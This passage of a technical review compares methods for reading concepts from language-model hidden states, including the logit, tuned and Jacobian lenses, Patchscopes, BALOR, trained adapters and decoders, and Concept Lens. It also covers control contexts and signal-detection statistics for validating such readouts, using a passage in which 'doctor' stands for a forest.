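The logit lens works well only if a middle layer uses roughly the same coordinates as the last one. As a toy example, suppose a hidden state has two entries, and the unembedding matrix takes the first as the score for "forest" and the second as the score for "hospital". A middle-layer state of (1, 2) then favours "hospital". But if the later layers normally swap the entries, the state becomes (2, 1), which favours "forest", so an accurate lens has to make the same swap before applying the unembedding matrix.

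Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, compute such a correction from the model's own behaviour. They use a Jacobian, a matrix of derivatives that gives the effect of a very small change in a middle-layer state on the final-layer state. For each layer, they take the average

$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}_{t,\;t'\ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

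The average covers 1,000 ordinary text samples of 128 tokens, the positions $t$ in each sample, and the effects at each position $t'$ from $t$ onward. Including later positions lets the lens pick up words that the model may say later. Averaging over many texts removes much of what is specific to any one text and leaves a state's general tendency to make the model say a word.

To read a state, the researcher multiplies it by this matrix and then applies the model's usual last steps:

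$$\text{lens}(h_\ell)=\text{softmax}\left(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\right)$$

If $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix, the Jacobian lens reduces to the logit lens. In Patchscopes notation, the Jacobian lens is another choice of $f$, with insertion at the last layer.

| Method | Change to the state before insertion | Insertion layer | Does the inspection prompt affect the reading? |
|---|---|---|---|
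| Logit lens | None | Last | No |
| Tuned lens | Trained matrix and constant | Last | No |
| Jacobian lens | Average effect of the later layers | Last | No |
| Identity prompt | None | Same as source | Yes |
| Description prompt | None | Same as source, or first | Yes |
| Attribute prompt | None | Each layer in turn | Yes |

The Jacobian lens can find concepts that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 processed "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens ranked "spider" highly in the middle layers. Reading the usage version similarly requires finding an unstated concept, since the model has to infer "forest" from the clues.

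Gurnee and colleagues also compared the three lenses on the same prompts, giving depth on a scale from 0 to 100. One prompt required the model to think of Mars to reach the answer "red". As depth increased, the Jacobian lens's top word changed from "color" to "Mars" to "red". The logit lens also found "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers, but below depth 58 it returned uninterpretable fragments such as "vah". The tuned lens gave "red" from depth 38 onwards and mostly skipped the intermediate steps. In a mental arithmetic task, the Jacobian and logit lenses both found the intermediate result "nine" and the answer "seven", but only the Jacobian lens found "arithmetic" and "math" in the layers below.

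They then measured how often each lens found a known intermediate concept in six sets of prompts. The Jacobian lens did best in all six. Its lead over the logit lens was modest in two sets and substantial in the other four, and the tuned lens came last overall. The Jacobian lens beat the other two even with averaging over only ten text samples.

The order reverses when the test is to predict the model's final output. The tuned lens is best at every depth, and the Jacobian lens is worse than the logit lens through most of the network. This matters for the original evidence for Patchscopes, which used precision at 1 and surprisal. Both measure agreement with the final output, so a method can do well on them and still be poor at finding a concept that the model represents but isn't about to write.

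In *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, Wang and Reid (2026) gave Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model, a prompt about the currency of "the country shaped like a boot". The Jacobian lens recovered "Italy" from a state 39 layers below the lens's target layer. Across texts in general, however, the lens's top word at that distance matched the model's final output only 2% of the time.

The Jacobian lens's rankings are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the network, and Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether the concepts are missing there or the lens fails to find them. The lens also gives one score per token, so "photosynthesis" shows up only as "phot". A target concept whose name takes several tokens would have the same problem. Gurnee and colleagues built an extension for longer words from the states that precede each word in specially written passages, but it sometimes gives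 the answer too early, as the tuned lens does.

### Checking Patchscopes with a lens

A lens is most useful as a check when the inspection prompt may have influenced the result, because a lens has no examples to imitate, no placeholder and no generated text that could drift. If an identity prompt yields "forest" from the state at "doctor", and the Jacobian lens also ranks "forest" near the top for that state, the prompt's wording is unlikely to have produced the word. Gurnee and colleagues see the methods as complementary. Patchscopes and other methods that generate descriptions can express relations and longer phrases, but they require more computation and are more likely to produce descriptions with no basis in the state.

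The check works best in the middle layers and for targets that are a single token. If Patchscopes returns "forest" from an early layer and the lens returns noise, the layers above the insertion may have computed the concept, or the lens may not work at that depth. Wang and Reid found the second problem in Ouro-2.6B, a model that runs the same 48 layers four times. A lens aimed at the final output returned only punctuation for the first three passes. Lenses aimed at the end of each pass returned meaningful words from the second pass onwards, so the first lens had missed content that was present in the second and third passes.

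A lens can also miss something that the model is using. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a passage in which the next word had to be an adjective. When the question before the passage asked for the next word, the model gave an adjective, but the word "adjective" was not among the lens's top words anywhere in the passage. When the question asked for the part of speech, "adjective" appeared among them at three positions. "Forest" could likewise be missing from the top words until a question asks for a name, even if the model has understood the passage.

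When Patchscopes and a lens agree, the evidence is weaker than two independent confirmations, because the methods share several sources of error. Both start from the same hidden state, so if a passage mentions a doctor before it mentions loggers, neither method can find the loggers in the state at "doctor". In the last layers, both tend to return the next word of the passage. Both also express the result in the model's own vocabulary, which favours concepts with short, common names. Neither shows whether the model uses the concept it finds, although researchers can test that by editing a state along a lens direction.

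For remapped words, the most serious error these methods share is mistaking the passage's topic for what the word refers to. As Gurnee and colleagues note, a list with "spider", "legs" and "eight" shows that these concepts are present but not how they relate. A list with "doctor", "deer" and "forest" could likewise come from a passage about a doctor who lives in a forest. An identity prompt can also return "forest" because that concept is present, even if the word doesn't refer to a forest.

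The definition version can also produce a false reading in another way. Gurnee and colleagues had models copy an unrelated sentence after a prompt that mentioned some concept. The mention alone usually brought the concept to the top of the lens ranking at some point during the copying, almost as often as an instruction to concentrate on it did. "Forest" could therefore rank highly at "doctor" simply because the definition contains the word "forest". To check for this, a researcher can run both methods on a state from an ordinary word in the same passage, such as "village". If they return "forest" there too, the reading at "doctor" is weak evidence of what "doctor" means.

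## When does a Patchscopes reading reflect the state rather than the prompt?

The word Patchscopes returns depends on the inserted state, the wording of the inspection prompt, and the word associations the model learned in training. For a remapped word, those associations make the old meaning more likely, so Patchscopes could return "hospital" even when the state represents a forest. The prompt can also make the new meaning more likely, for instance by offering "forest" as an option.

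### Purple broccoli

In *Faithful-Patchscopes*, Gong, Yang and colleagues (2026) used objects in unusual colours to study how old associations influence Patchscopes readings. In their main example, they take the state at "broccoli" from the source prompt "Here is a purple broccoli" and insert it into the inspection prompt "The color of x is green or purple?" The model answers "green".

To find more such cases, they took 1,146 object names and looked up the two colours that appeared most often with each name in a text collection similar to Llama's training data. They then asked four models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, for each object's colour without any context, putting the two options in both orders. If a model chose the more common colour both times, they counted the noun as biased for that model. This gave 166 biased nouns for Llama2-7b and up to 516 for Qwen3-4b. (Smaller sets covered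 gender, age, and the country or religion that models associate with a name.)

In the test, the source prompt always gave the object its less common colour, and the score was the share of readings that named this colour. Scores were lower for biased nouns than for the others in all four models, by 11.84% to 28.47%, averaging 18.84%. The paper doesn't specify whether these are percentage points or relative losses. Scores for biased nouns were only 23% to 48%. A model that always picked the first option would have scored 50%, because the researchers averaged over both orders of the options. When the inspection prompt gave only a few examples of other objects' colours and no options, the scores fell to between 5% and 18%.

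The bias was more common when one colour appeared much more often with the noun than the other. But the size of this difference poorly predicted which individual nouns were biased. Given one biased and one unbiased noun, the biased noun had the larger difference only 58% to 62% of the time.

These readings tend towards the ordinary colour, but it is less clear where the contextual colour gets lost. The inspection prompt can lose "purple" only if the state at "broccoli" contains it. If attention never brought "purple" into that state, "green" would be a faithful reading. Gong, Yang and colleagues used the logit lens to check which colour the states favoured, but they did so on a version of the source prompt that ended with a question about the colour, which could itself have brought "purple" into the state.

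### Subtracting what the model would say anyway

Gong, Yang and colleagues propose BALOR (Bias Alignment through Logit Recalibration) to counter the bias. It uses a second prompt, such as "The color of broccoli is green or purple?", with the original word in place of the placeholder and no inserted state. The model's answer to this prompt shows what it would say without the context.

Let $z(w)$ be the logit of a word $w$ after the inspection prompt with the inserted state, and $z^*(w)$ its logit after the unpatched prompt. The difference between them is the effect of replacing the plain word with the state. BALOR adds this difference to the original logit again, with a weight $\alpha$:

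$$z'(w)=z(w)+\alpha\,[z(w)-z^*(w)]=(1+\alpha)\,z(w)-\alpha\,z^*(w)$$

Log odds are differences between logits, so subtracting this equation for "hospital" from the one for "forest" gives

$$D'=D+\alpha\,(D-D^*)$$

Here $D$ is the log odds of "forest" over "hospital" with the inserted state, $D^*$ is the same quantity for the unpatched prompt, and $D'$ is the corrected value. If inserting the state moved the log odds towards "forest", a large enough $\alpha$ always puts "forest" ahead. When $D$ is negative, this happens once $\alpha$ exceeds $-D/(D-D^*)$.

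The next table works this out for the doctor passage with invented logits.

| What stands at the placeholder | "hospital" | "forest" | Log odds of "forest" | Corrected, $\alpha=1$ | Corrected, $\alpha=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The plain word "doctor" | 5 | 1 | −4 | | |
| State from the usage version | 4 | 3 | −1 | +2 | +5 |
| State from the control passage | 4 | 2 | −2 | 0 | +2 |

Without the correction, the reading of the state from the usage version is "hospital", which is about 2.7 times as probable as "forest". "Forest" becomes the more probable word when $\alpha$ exceeds one third, and at $\alpha=1$ it is about 7.4 times as probable as "hospital".

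In the control passage, "doctor" has its ordinary meaning, but the mentions of moss and deer make "forest" slightly more likely, and with $\alpha=2$ the corrected reading is wrongly "forest" there too. A state that had only lost some of the ordinary meaning of "doctor" would produce the same error. For remapped words, comparing the usage version with the control passage is therefore safer than comparing it with the plain word. In the example, the log odds are 1 unit higher in the usage version than in the control passage.

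The colour experiments could not have revealed this error, because the less common colour was always the right answer and a method that always chose it would have scored 100%. The improvements in the following table are therefore large but hard to interpret. The figures are for biased nouns, using the more stable of two versions of BALOR.

| Model | Patchscopes, two options | BALOR, two options | Patchscopes, no options | BALOR, no options |
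|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7b | 37.1% | 49.4% | 5.4% | 52.1% |
| Llama3.2-1b | 39.1% | 71.7% | 14.2% | 69.8% |
| Llama3-8b | 23.4% | 56.4% | 11.0% | 47.6% |
| Qwen3-4b | 48.2% | 73.5% | 18.4% | 68.9% |

To find out how much of the gain is real, a researcher would also need to run source prompts with green broccoli and count how often BALOR wrongly returns "purple".

Telling the model to use only evidence from the input is an unreliable alternative. In the two-option format, one such instruction raised Llama3.2-1b's colour score from 39% to 59% but cut Qwen3-4b's gender score from 35% to 9%. It occasionally beat BALOR by a wide margin, as on the gender task without options, where Llama2-7b scored 82% with the instruction and 38% with BALOR.

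BALOR can also promote nonsense when it corrects the whole vocabulary. Suppose inserting the state raises the logit of a meaningless word fragment from −8 to −1 (these numbers are also invented). With $\alpha=1$, the fragment's corrected logit is 6, higher than the 5 for "forest". It therefore makes sense to correct only a fixed list of candidates or words that already had a reasonable probability.

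### The arrow that outranks the cat

Even when no old meaning competes, the format of the inspection prompt can account for most of the probability. For example, *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) studies models with extra training on one narrow subject, including a version of Qwen2.5 7B that had learned to prefer cats from training on number sequences. The researchers ran this model and the original on 10,000 unrelated texts and calculated the average difference between their hidden states at each of the first five tokens. They scaled this difference, inserted it at the final "?" of an identity prompt and recorded the probabilities for the next token.

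The most probable token was "->", with probability 0.953. A line break came second, "cat" fifth, "tiger" ninth and "kitty" tenth. The arrow and the line break are part of the identity prompt's format. Scoring only the top word would count this reading as a failure, but three cat words in the top ten strongly suggest that the inserted vector had something to do with cats.

The study instead counted how many of the top 20 tokens were relevant to the training subject. A grading model, given the subject, judged relevance. The researchers reported the best score from five positions, which inflates the results, so they compared these scores with scores from ordinary hidden states. An AI agent given the readings and examples of text steered by the same vectors was more than twice as good at identifying the broad training objective as agents that could only chat with the models.

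The arrow may be less dominant for the state at "doctor" than for a difference between two models. A researcher should still either read the word after the arrow or leave formatting tokens out of the ranking.

### Could a reader of the text do as well?

A reading can be correct and depend on the inserted state, yet reveal nothing about the model beyond its input text. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) calls information privileged if it can be accessed from a model's internal states but not by prompting the model. The paper tests whether common benchmarks for Patchscopes and similar methods require privileged information.

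In each of their six categories, the task was to give a fact about a subject, such as the currency of the United States. Patchscopes received the hidden state at the last token of the source text. A second method, from *LatentQA* (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, 2026), used a copy of the model trained to answer questions about hidden states, and it received the states at all positions. The baseline was the same model given only the source text and the question, with no hidden states. The table gives the accuracy for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

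| Category | Text only | Patchscopes | Trained decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currency of a country | 82% | 31% | 79% |
| Country a food comes from | 58% | 21% | 45% |
| Position of an athlete | 59% | 41% | 66% |
| Sport of an athlete | 76% | 73% | 84% |
| Company behind a product | 67% | 32% | 67% |
| Constellation of a star | 43% | 28% | 41% |
| Average | 64% | 38% | 64% |

The trained decoder was significantly better than the baseline in the two athlete categories and significantly worse for foods. Patchscopes did worse than the baseline in every category, even though it was scored as correct if any insertion layer produced the right answer. With another model, Ministral-8B, the averages were 68% for text only, 27% for Patchscopes and 61% for the trained decoder.

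The decoders must have recovered the subject from the hidden states, because they never saw the source text. But the benchmark can't show whether the states also held the answer or the decoder supplied it.

Li and colleagues then showed that recovering the text is a realistic explanation. They trained a separate model to reconstruct the source text from layer-15 states and had the original model answer from this reconstruction. With the states at all positions, accuracy was 82% for currencies, 59% for foods and 68% for products, at least as good as the trained decoder, but somewhat lower for the athlete categories. With a single state, the best reconstruction model gave 44% accuracy for currencies, compared with 31% for Patchscopes, but only 5% for constellations, compared with 28%.

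### Whose knowledge does the decoder report?

A stronger test gives the model under study and the decoder different knowledge. Li and colleagues invented people with a home country, a favourite food and four other attributes, and trained a model on their biographies. They then decoded its hidden states with a model that had never seen the biographies. When the attributes were invented as well as the people, both Patchscopes and the trained decoder scored 0% in all six categories.

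This zero is partly due to the design, since a decoder would have to spell out an invented word it had never encountered. Another version avoided this problem by shuffling real countries, foods and sports, so that a person's name gave no hint of the right answer. The trained decoder scored at most 8% there. Its answers matched the unshuffled attributes better, which suggests that it was guessing from the names. Patchscopes reached 24% for sports and 27% for board games, but Li and colleagues attribute this to the small number of common answers and the many layers at which it could happen to give the right one.

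The most convincing evidence comes from the reverse experiment, in which the decoder had learned the invented facts and the model that produced the states had not. A decoder that reported only what those states contained should have scored zero, but Patchscopes scored 24% to 50% and the trained decoder 12% to 45%, depending on the category. The state probably identified the person, and the decoder added the facts it had learned about them.

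For the doctor passage, the same model can produce and decode the state, which rules out a difference in knowledge between two models. But the model might still infer the forest only in the layers above the insertion.

### What defenders can reply

Someone defending these decoders could object that the text-only baseline is the wrong standard for a concept mapping, because the mapping only needs to show that information about the concept has reached one particular state. A Patchscopes reading can support that claim even if a text-only reader can infer the concept from the passage just as well. I find this argument persuasive for decodability, but it doesn't support the claim that the model had already worked out the concept.

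Pan and colleagues told a model to pretend to be a famous person and gave it ordinary requests. They then used a trained decoder to try to identify the person from the hidden states at the user's messages, which didn't contain the instruction. GPT-4 tried to do the same from the text of the user's messages and the model's replies. The decoder was 18.7 percentage points more accurate than GPT-4 when choosing from 25 scientists, and 2.7 points more accurate with an easier list of 25 people and characters. Nobody could have identified the person from the user's messages alone, so the states must have carried information from the earlier instruction.

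This result is close to what a doctor readout needs, because it shows that later states can contain readable information about earlier text. But the instruction named the person, so the result doesn't show that the decoder recovered something that wasn't anywhere in the model's input.

Pan and colleagues acknowledge that their decoder may invent answers, but argue that it could not do so well on reading tasks if it invented most of them. The text-only baseline weakens this argument for the six fact categories, where a decoder can score well by recognising the subject and adding its own knowledge, but it doesn't weaken the result for hidden personas. Li and colleagues ask for tests that control where the answer comes from, rather than rejecting such decoders altogether, and note that they worked with fairly small models.

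### Training a small adapter

Patchscopes readings can be unreliable partly because a middle-layer state differs from what an early layer normally receives. *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts* (Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the inserted vector stood for event-handling code. Without training, the model described it as a small hill, a detection device or a formal meeting, depending on how strongly the vector was scaled. All three descriptions were fluent, so a reader could not tell from the wording that they were wrong.

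Their remedy is an adapter, a small trained transformation that they apply before inserting the vector. The simplest useful version multiplies the vector by a number $a$ and adds a constant vector $b$:

$$f(h)=a\,h+b$$

For Llama-3.1-8B, $a$ and $b$ together contain only 4,097 adjustable numbers. The researchers trained them on vectors with known descriptions to make the right description more probable, and left the language model unchanged.

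One training set came from prompts such as "Tell me about" followed by one of 49,637 Wikipedia topics. A reading counted as correct if the right topic was the closest match to the generated description. On topics held back from training, a large adapter with 16.8 million trainable parameters found the right one 94% of the time when allowed six attempts at different scales, against 1% without training. With one attempt, it scored 82.9%, while the much smaller simple adapter reached 79.4% with six.

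The 94% applies to the kind of vectors the adapter was trained on. Pepper and colleagues also tested adapters on features, which are directions that a separate network finds in hidden states. They had a model write texts to match each description and measured how often the feature responded to them. On two sets of features, the large topic adapter scored 22% and 32%, below the untrained method's 30% and 36%. The simple adapter carried over much better, scoring 39% and 47%.

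Adapters trained on features can outperform the labels they learn from. In Llama-3.3-70B, the best adapter scored 69.7%, compared with 50.0% for the original labels and 60.4% when the researchers added five paraphrases of each label. The size of the advantage depends on the comparison. Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues report 71% against 63% in *Self-Interpretable Concept Representations*, a version of the work for the ICLR conference.

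The constant vector $b$ is the same for every state, yet it accounts for about 85% of the reduction in error when the model predicts the labels of features held back from training. Much of that reduction may therefore come from learning what labels generally look like. When the researchers inserted $b$ alone, the model wrote generic descriptions in the style of the training labels. But a constant vector can't produce thousands of different topic names, so the topic results show that the adapter also passes on information from the state.

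Pepper and colleagues also looked for concepts that a model needs but never writes. To complete "The author of the novel The Republic was born in the city of", the model has to get from the book to Plato and then to Athens. They generated ten descriptions at every layer and token for 500 such questions. The missing name appeared at least once for 91.0% of the questions with the simple adapter and 56.4% without it. But even on questions where both methods succeeded, it appeared in only 4.26% of the descriptions with the adapter and 0.38% without it. With so many descriptions per question, a single correct name is weak evidence unless wrong names appear much less often. A reader given only the text could also name Plato, so the experiment doesn't answer the objection from Li and colleagues.

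An adapter could make readings of remapped words less accurate. The topic data pair each word with its ordinary meaning, which may teach the adapter to turn anything resembling "doctor" into a medical description. A researcher should therefore test it on familiar words in new senses before using it on the doctor passage.

### Training the decoder itself

Pan and colleagues go further and train the decoder, the model that reads the hidden states. They collected 16,732 examples, each with a prompt and questions about how the model would respond. In one example, the decoder receives hidden states from the prompt "Imagine you are a pirate. What color is the sky?" along with the question "How will the assistant speak?", and it learns to answer "Like a pirate".

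The decoder could simply find the word "pirate" in the states at the instruction. To prevent this, Pan and colleagues sometimes hid those states and gave the decoder only the states at "What color is the sky?", so it had to rely on what attention had carried over from the instruction. The same precaution would also suit the definition version of the doctor passage, where a decoder could otherwise find "forest" in the state at the word itself.

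Training the decoder greatly improves accuracy. In Pan and colleagues' own tests on the six fact categories, their decoder was on average 38.2 percentage points more accurate than Patchscopes. Accuracy also rose with model size, from 12% at 1 billion parameters to 92% at 8 billion on the list of 25 scientists. But a decoder that has learned to answer questions well may also have learned to guess well, as the experiments with invented people suggest.

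Fine-tuning the decoder risks teaching it to guess, and it isn't clearly more accurate than training an adapter. When Pepper and colleagues trained both on the same data, the fine-tuned decoder scored 81.6% on topics and the large adapter 82.9%. On features, the fine-tuned decoder scored 62.3% and the simple adapter 59.2%. An adapter also leaves the model unchanged, so the same model produces the states and reads them. That limits how much it can learn to guess, but doesn't remove the associations the model already had.

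### Proposing concepts and scoring them separately

A generated description depends on both how well a phrase fits the state and how readily the model writes that phrase. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) separates these two factors with a method called Concept Lens.

Concept Lens first proposes candidate concepts. In one example, the model has to complete a sentence about the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light. The answer is "event horizon", and the unstated concept is "black hole". The Jacobian lens can return only single tokens, and it ranks "black" eighth. Concept Lens gives the model the source text and prompts it to complete a concept that starts with "black", which produces candidates such as "black hole".

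To score a candidate, the method needs a vector for the whole phrase. It puts the phrase into a fixed text that asks the model to keep the concept in mind and then states that the capital of France is Paris. It takes the hidden states at the sentence about Paris, subtracts their usual values and averages the rest into a vector $v_C$. If this vector and the state $h$ come from the same layer, the ranking depends on the cosine between their effects on the model's output, as estimated by the Jacobian lens:

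$$\text{score}(C)\propto\cos\big(\text{norm}(J_\ell v_C),\;\text{norm}(J_\ell h)\big)$$

The probability of writing the phrase doesn't enter into the score, so a familiar phrase gains no direct advantage from being easy to generate.

Gong, Huang and Wang tested this on 2,400 sentences in five models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. Concept Lens ranked the unstated concept in the top ten at some middle layer for 36.6% of the sentences on average. With the R-lens, a variant of the Jacobian lens designed for early layers, it reached 54.5%. A method with a fixed list of concepts reached 21.7%. When the researchers added the right concept to the candidates, the success rate was between 80% and 99%, so most failures occurred because the candidates didn't include the right concept.

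The proposal step uses the source text, so the reading could reflect the text alone. To test this, the researchers kept the candidates and their vectors fixed and swapped only the states of two paired sentences. With the sentence's own state, the correct concept ranked in the top ten in 61% to 87% of cases, depending on the model. With the partner's state, this fell to between 1% and 10%. The choice therefore depends on the state and not just on which candidates the text suggests.

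Scoring each candidate by its probability given the source text worked nearly as well as Concept Lens in some models. On the same candidate lists, Concept Lens with the R-lens put the right concept in the top ten in 98% of cases for Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 71% for text probability. For Llama-3.3-70B, the figures were 90% and 88%. For Qwen3-14B, text probability ranked the right concept first more often, in 33% of cases compared with 20%. The comparison also favored Concept Lens by counting its best result across several layers.

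The researchers then tested whether the vectors could change the model's answers. In 2,400 swaps per model, they removed one concept's vector from the state and added its partner's. The partner's answer entered the top ten in 28% to 61% of trials. In 16% to 59% of trials, the original answer also dropped out of the top ten. Random vectors of the same size had this effect in less than 2% of trials.

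These swaps used the concepts the researchers had assigned to each sentence, whether or not Concept Lens had found them. They show that the vectors can influence the model, but not whether any particular reading is right. An answer can also enter the top ten without being the one the model gives.

For the doctor passage, exchanging the states is the most useful part of the method. A researcher could score the same candidates, such as "pine forest" and "village hospital", with states from the usage version and from the control passage. If "pine forest" scored higher with the usage version's states than with the control's, the difference would be harder to attribute to the topic alone.

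## How can a readout be validated before it is trusted?

A readout is easiest to check when the researcher already knows the answer. The writer of the doctor passage knows that "doctor" stands for a forest, and human readers can confirm it. But a readout can return "forest" for reasons unrelated to that mapping, so the researcher also needs passages where "forest" is the wrong answer or where nothing in the text supports it.

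### Control contexts for the doctor passage

Each context in the table changes one thing about the usage version and tests one rival explanation.

| Context | Change to the passage | What a good readout should return | Rival explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mapping | An ordinary doctor lives among the moss and the deer (the control passage) | "physician" or similar | Woodland words alone produce "forest" |
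| Different target | "The doctor rises in the hills. Trout swim in it, and in April the whole doctor floods the meadows." | "river" | The readout returns "forest" for any odd use of "doctor" |
| Shuffled sentences | The same sentences in random order | "forest", but less often | The readout adds up associations and ignores what each clue describes |
| Neutral or invented word | "The blick begins behind the last houses of the village." | "forest" | After a failure at "doctor": the clues are too vague, or the readout can't return "forest" at all |
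| Blank | "The ____ begins behind the last houses of the village." | "forest" much less often | The topic produces "forest", whatever "doctor" means |

The most important check is the blank version, in which the researcher deletes every "doctor" from the passage but still asks what "doctor" refers to. If the answer is "forest" as often as before, the readout detects the topic of the passage rather than the word's new meaning. The model may have guessed that "doctor" belongs in the gap, but in that case it linked the word to "forest" while processing the question. For Patchscopes, the researcher compares the state at the gap with the state at "doctor". If they yield "forest" equally often, the word contributed nothing to the readout.

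The control without a mapping catches readouts that overcorrect for the ordinary meaning, as BALOR can. The invented word helps explain failures. If a readout returns "forest" for "blick" but "hospital" for "doctor", the clues are sufficient and the ordinary meaning of "doctor" is interfering. Wang made this comparison with neutral words such as "class".

Shuffling sentences is the weakest control for a short passage, because "in October the whole doctor turns yellow" links the word to the forest wherever the sentence appears. Shuffling works better in longer texts, where moving sentences separates pronouns such as "it" from their referents. It also changes which clues come before "doctor", so researchers should read hidden states from a neutral closing sentence instead of at "doctor".

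### Invented words have associations too

An invented word can affect the result even though it has no ordinary meaning. In *Repetition Without Exclusivity*, Cacioli (2026) tested whether small language models, like young children, tend to apply a new word to an object that has no name yet. One prompt had the form "there is a ball and a dax. the blick is the". A model showed this tendency if it then gave "blick" a higher probability than "ball".

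Cacioli trained 45 models of 3 to 34 million parameters on speech addressed to children and tested them with five versions of the context. Guessing would get 4 of the 8 items right on average.

| Context before "the blick is the" | Items that fit the habit, out of 8 |
|---|---|
| An invented word only | 6.0 |
| Nothing | 3.1 |
| A familiar and an invented word | 2.7 |
| The same two words in reverse order | 2.3 |
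| A familiar word only | 0.7 |

The highest score came from a context with no familiar object to rule out. The context that sets up the actual choice scored slightly lower than no context. Cacioli concludes that mentioning one invented word makes other invented words more probable because their vectors are similar, while mentioning a familiar noun makes them less probable. A researcher who ran only the highest-scoring version would have wrongly concluded that the models have the habit being tested.

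These models are tiny, and Cacioli had to choose starting vectors for the invented words, so the results are weak evidence of how a large model would treat "blick". The design is still useful for the doctor passage because it adds and removes each ingredient separately. Averaging over several invented words would also help, since any one of them may resemble real words or split into tokens with their own meanings.

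### Hits and false alarms

With the controls, the researcher can count hits, where the readout gives the target when the passage sets up the mapping, and false alarms, where it gives the target when the passage doesn't. The table uses invented counts to compare two readouts on 100 usage passages, each with its own word pair, and 100 matching control passages.

| | Readout A | Readout B |
|---|---|---|
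| Accuracy on usage passages (hits) | 80 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| False alarms on control passages | 60 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
| Share of "target" readings that are right | 57% | 89% |
| Sensitivity, $d'$ | 0.59 | 2.12 |
| Criterion, $c$ | −0.55 | +0.22 |

A report that gave only the accuracy on usage passages would rate the readouts as equal. The last two rows come from signal-detection theory, which treats a readout as an observer that reports a signal whenever the evidence exceeds some threshold. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), which applies the theory to the question of when language models act, gives the formulas. With hit rate $H$, false-alarm rate $F$ and $z$ the inverse of the standard normal distribution function,

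$$d'=z(H)-z(F),\qquad c=-\tfrac12\big(z(H)+z(F)\big)$$

Sensitivity measures how well the readout separates the two kinds of passage. The criterion measures how readily it names the target, with negative values for a readout that does so easily. Readout A gets most of its hits from being easy to trigger. (The formulas assume that the evidence has a normal distribution with the same spread in both kinds of passage, so it is worth reporting the counts as well.)

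In *Latent Introspection* (2026), Qwen-32B had to identify concepts that researchers had injected into its internal states. It answered "programming" in 99.7% of the trials where programming was injected, but also in an average of 43.0% of trials with other concepts, so this answer was only 2.3 times as likely when it was right. It answered "love" in only 38.9% of the trials where love was injected, but this was 8.1 times its rate in other trials. The answer "love" is therefore better evidence that the named concept was injected than the answer "programming" is. However, an answer other than "programming" almost rules programming out.

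A small sample without false alarms doesn't prove that the false-alarm rate is zero. Lederman and Mahowald had no false alarms in 30 control runs with Qwen and 50 with Llama. At the 95% level, those results are compatible with true rates of up to about 10% for Qwen and 6% for Llama.

A readout also needs to be tested on cases where it should clearly succeed, because otherwise its failures can't be interpreted. Before measuring what ordinary models report about their own states, *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) tested its procedure on a model trained to detect injected vectors. The procedure gave a $d'$ of 5.15 on directions held out from that training, so a near-zero result in another model is unlikely to be caused by a flaw in the procedure.

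### Choosing the threshold on other words

Readouts that return a number need a threshold. In the log-probability example, the log odds of "forest" over "hospital" were −0.41 after the usage version and −2.30 after the control. A threshold of zero would reject both, while a threshold of −1 would accept only the usage version. Because it is always possible to find a threshold that separates two different numbers after seeing them, the researcher should choose the threshold on one set of word pairs and test it on another.

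Suppose 50 pairs for choosing the threshold give these invented results.

| Threshold | Hits | False alarms | Hit rate minus false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 of 50 | 2 of 50 | 0.36 |
| −1 | 40 of 50 | 6 of 50 | 0.68 |
| −2 | 47 of 50 | 24 of 50 | 0.46 |

The researcher picks a threshold of −1 and applies it to 50 new pairs, which gives 36 hits and 9 false alarms. The difference between the hit rate and the false-alarm rate is now 0.54. This is the figure to report, because the earlier 0.68 came partly from fitting the threshold to the original words. New passages about "doctor" would not be a fair test, since the threshold might suit only that word's ordinary associations.

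The same rule applies to the choice of layer, token and inspection prompt. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trains a language model to answer questions about another model's hidden states. For each test, the paper reports the score from the better of two handwritten prompts. Picking the better of two probably inflates a score only a little, but searching over 40 layers and five prompts could inflate it a lot.

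### Consistent and still wrong

A readout is reliable if it gives the same result when the researcher repeats it or changes something that shouldn't matter. It is valid if the result reflects what the researcher wants to measure. A readout that returned "forest" for every text would be perfectly reliable but not valid.

Goworek and Dubossarsky checked the reliability of their redefinition experiment by repeating it on 56 word pairs with four new wordings of the instruction, and the qualitative pattern was the same each time. But one wording told the model to change only how it interpreted the words, not how it produced them. A model that followed that instruction should still have completed the sentence about the cat with "mouse". The stable pattern is good evidence of reliability, but it also strengthens the suspicion that the task measures a rule for swapping words.

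Pita (2026), in *Correct Codes for the Wrong Reasons?*, argues that when a language model labels texts for social scientists, agreement with human coders shows that the model is a reliable coder, but both may rely on the same misleading cue. Pita cites a study in which ChatGPT and human raters scored transcripts of speed dates for romantic attraction. ChatGPT's scores correlated with the human ones at 0.21 to 0.35, but each set correlated at only about 0.12 with whether the daters exchanged contact details. Both treated negations as signs of rejection, although negations weakly predicted attraction in these conversations.

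Pita also argues that the prompt is part of the measuring instrument. On one collection of texts, a model labelled passages as being about authority 96% more often than human coders did. After the researchers added worked examples to the prompt, it did so 38% less often than the humans.

Agreement between two readouts that use the same prompt is weak evidence, because the prompt can bias both in the same way. If a researcher asks for one word after "the word 'doctor' refers to a" and then measures the log-probability of "forest" after the same phrase, anything in the phrase that favours "forest" affects both results. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two readouts each name the target in 80% of usage passages and 30% of controls. If their errors are independent, both name it in 64% of usage passages and 9% of controls, so agreement is 7.1 times as likely when the mapping is present. If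 they always err together, agreement is only 2.7 times as likely, so the second readout adds no evidence. The researcher can see which case is closer by checking whether both readouts wrongly name the target on the same control passages.

### Accurate readouts that measure something else

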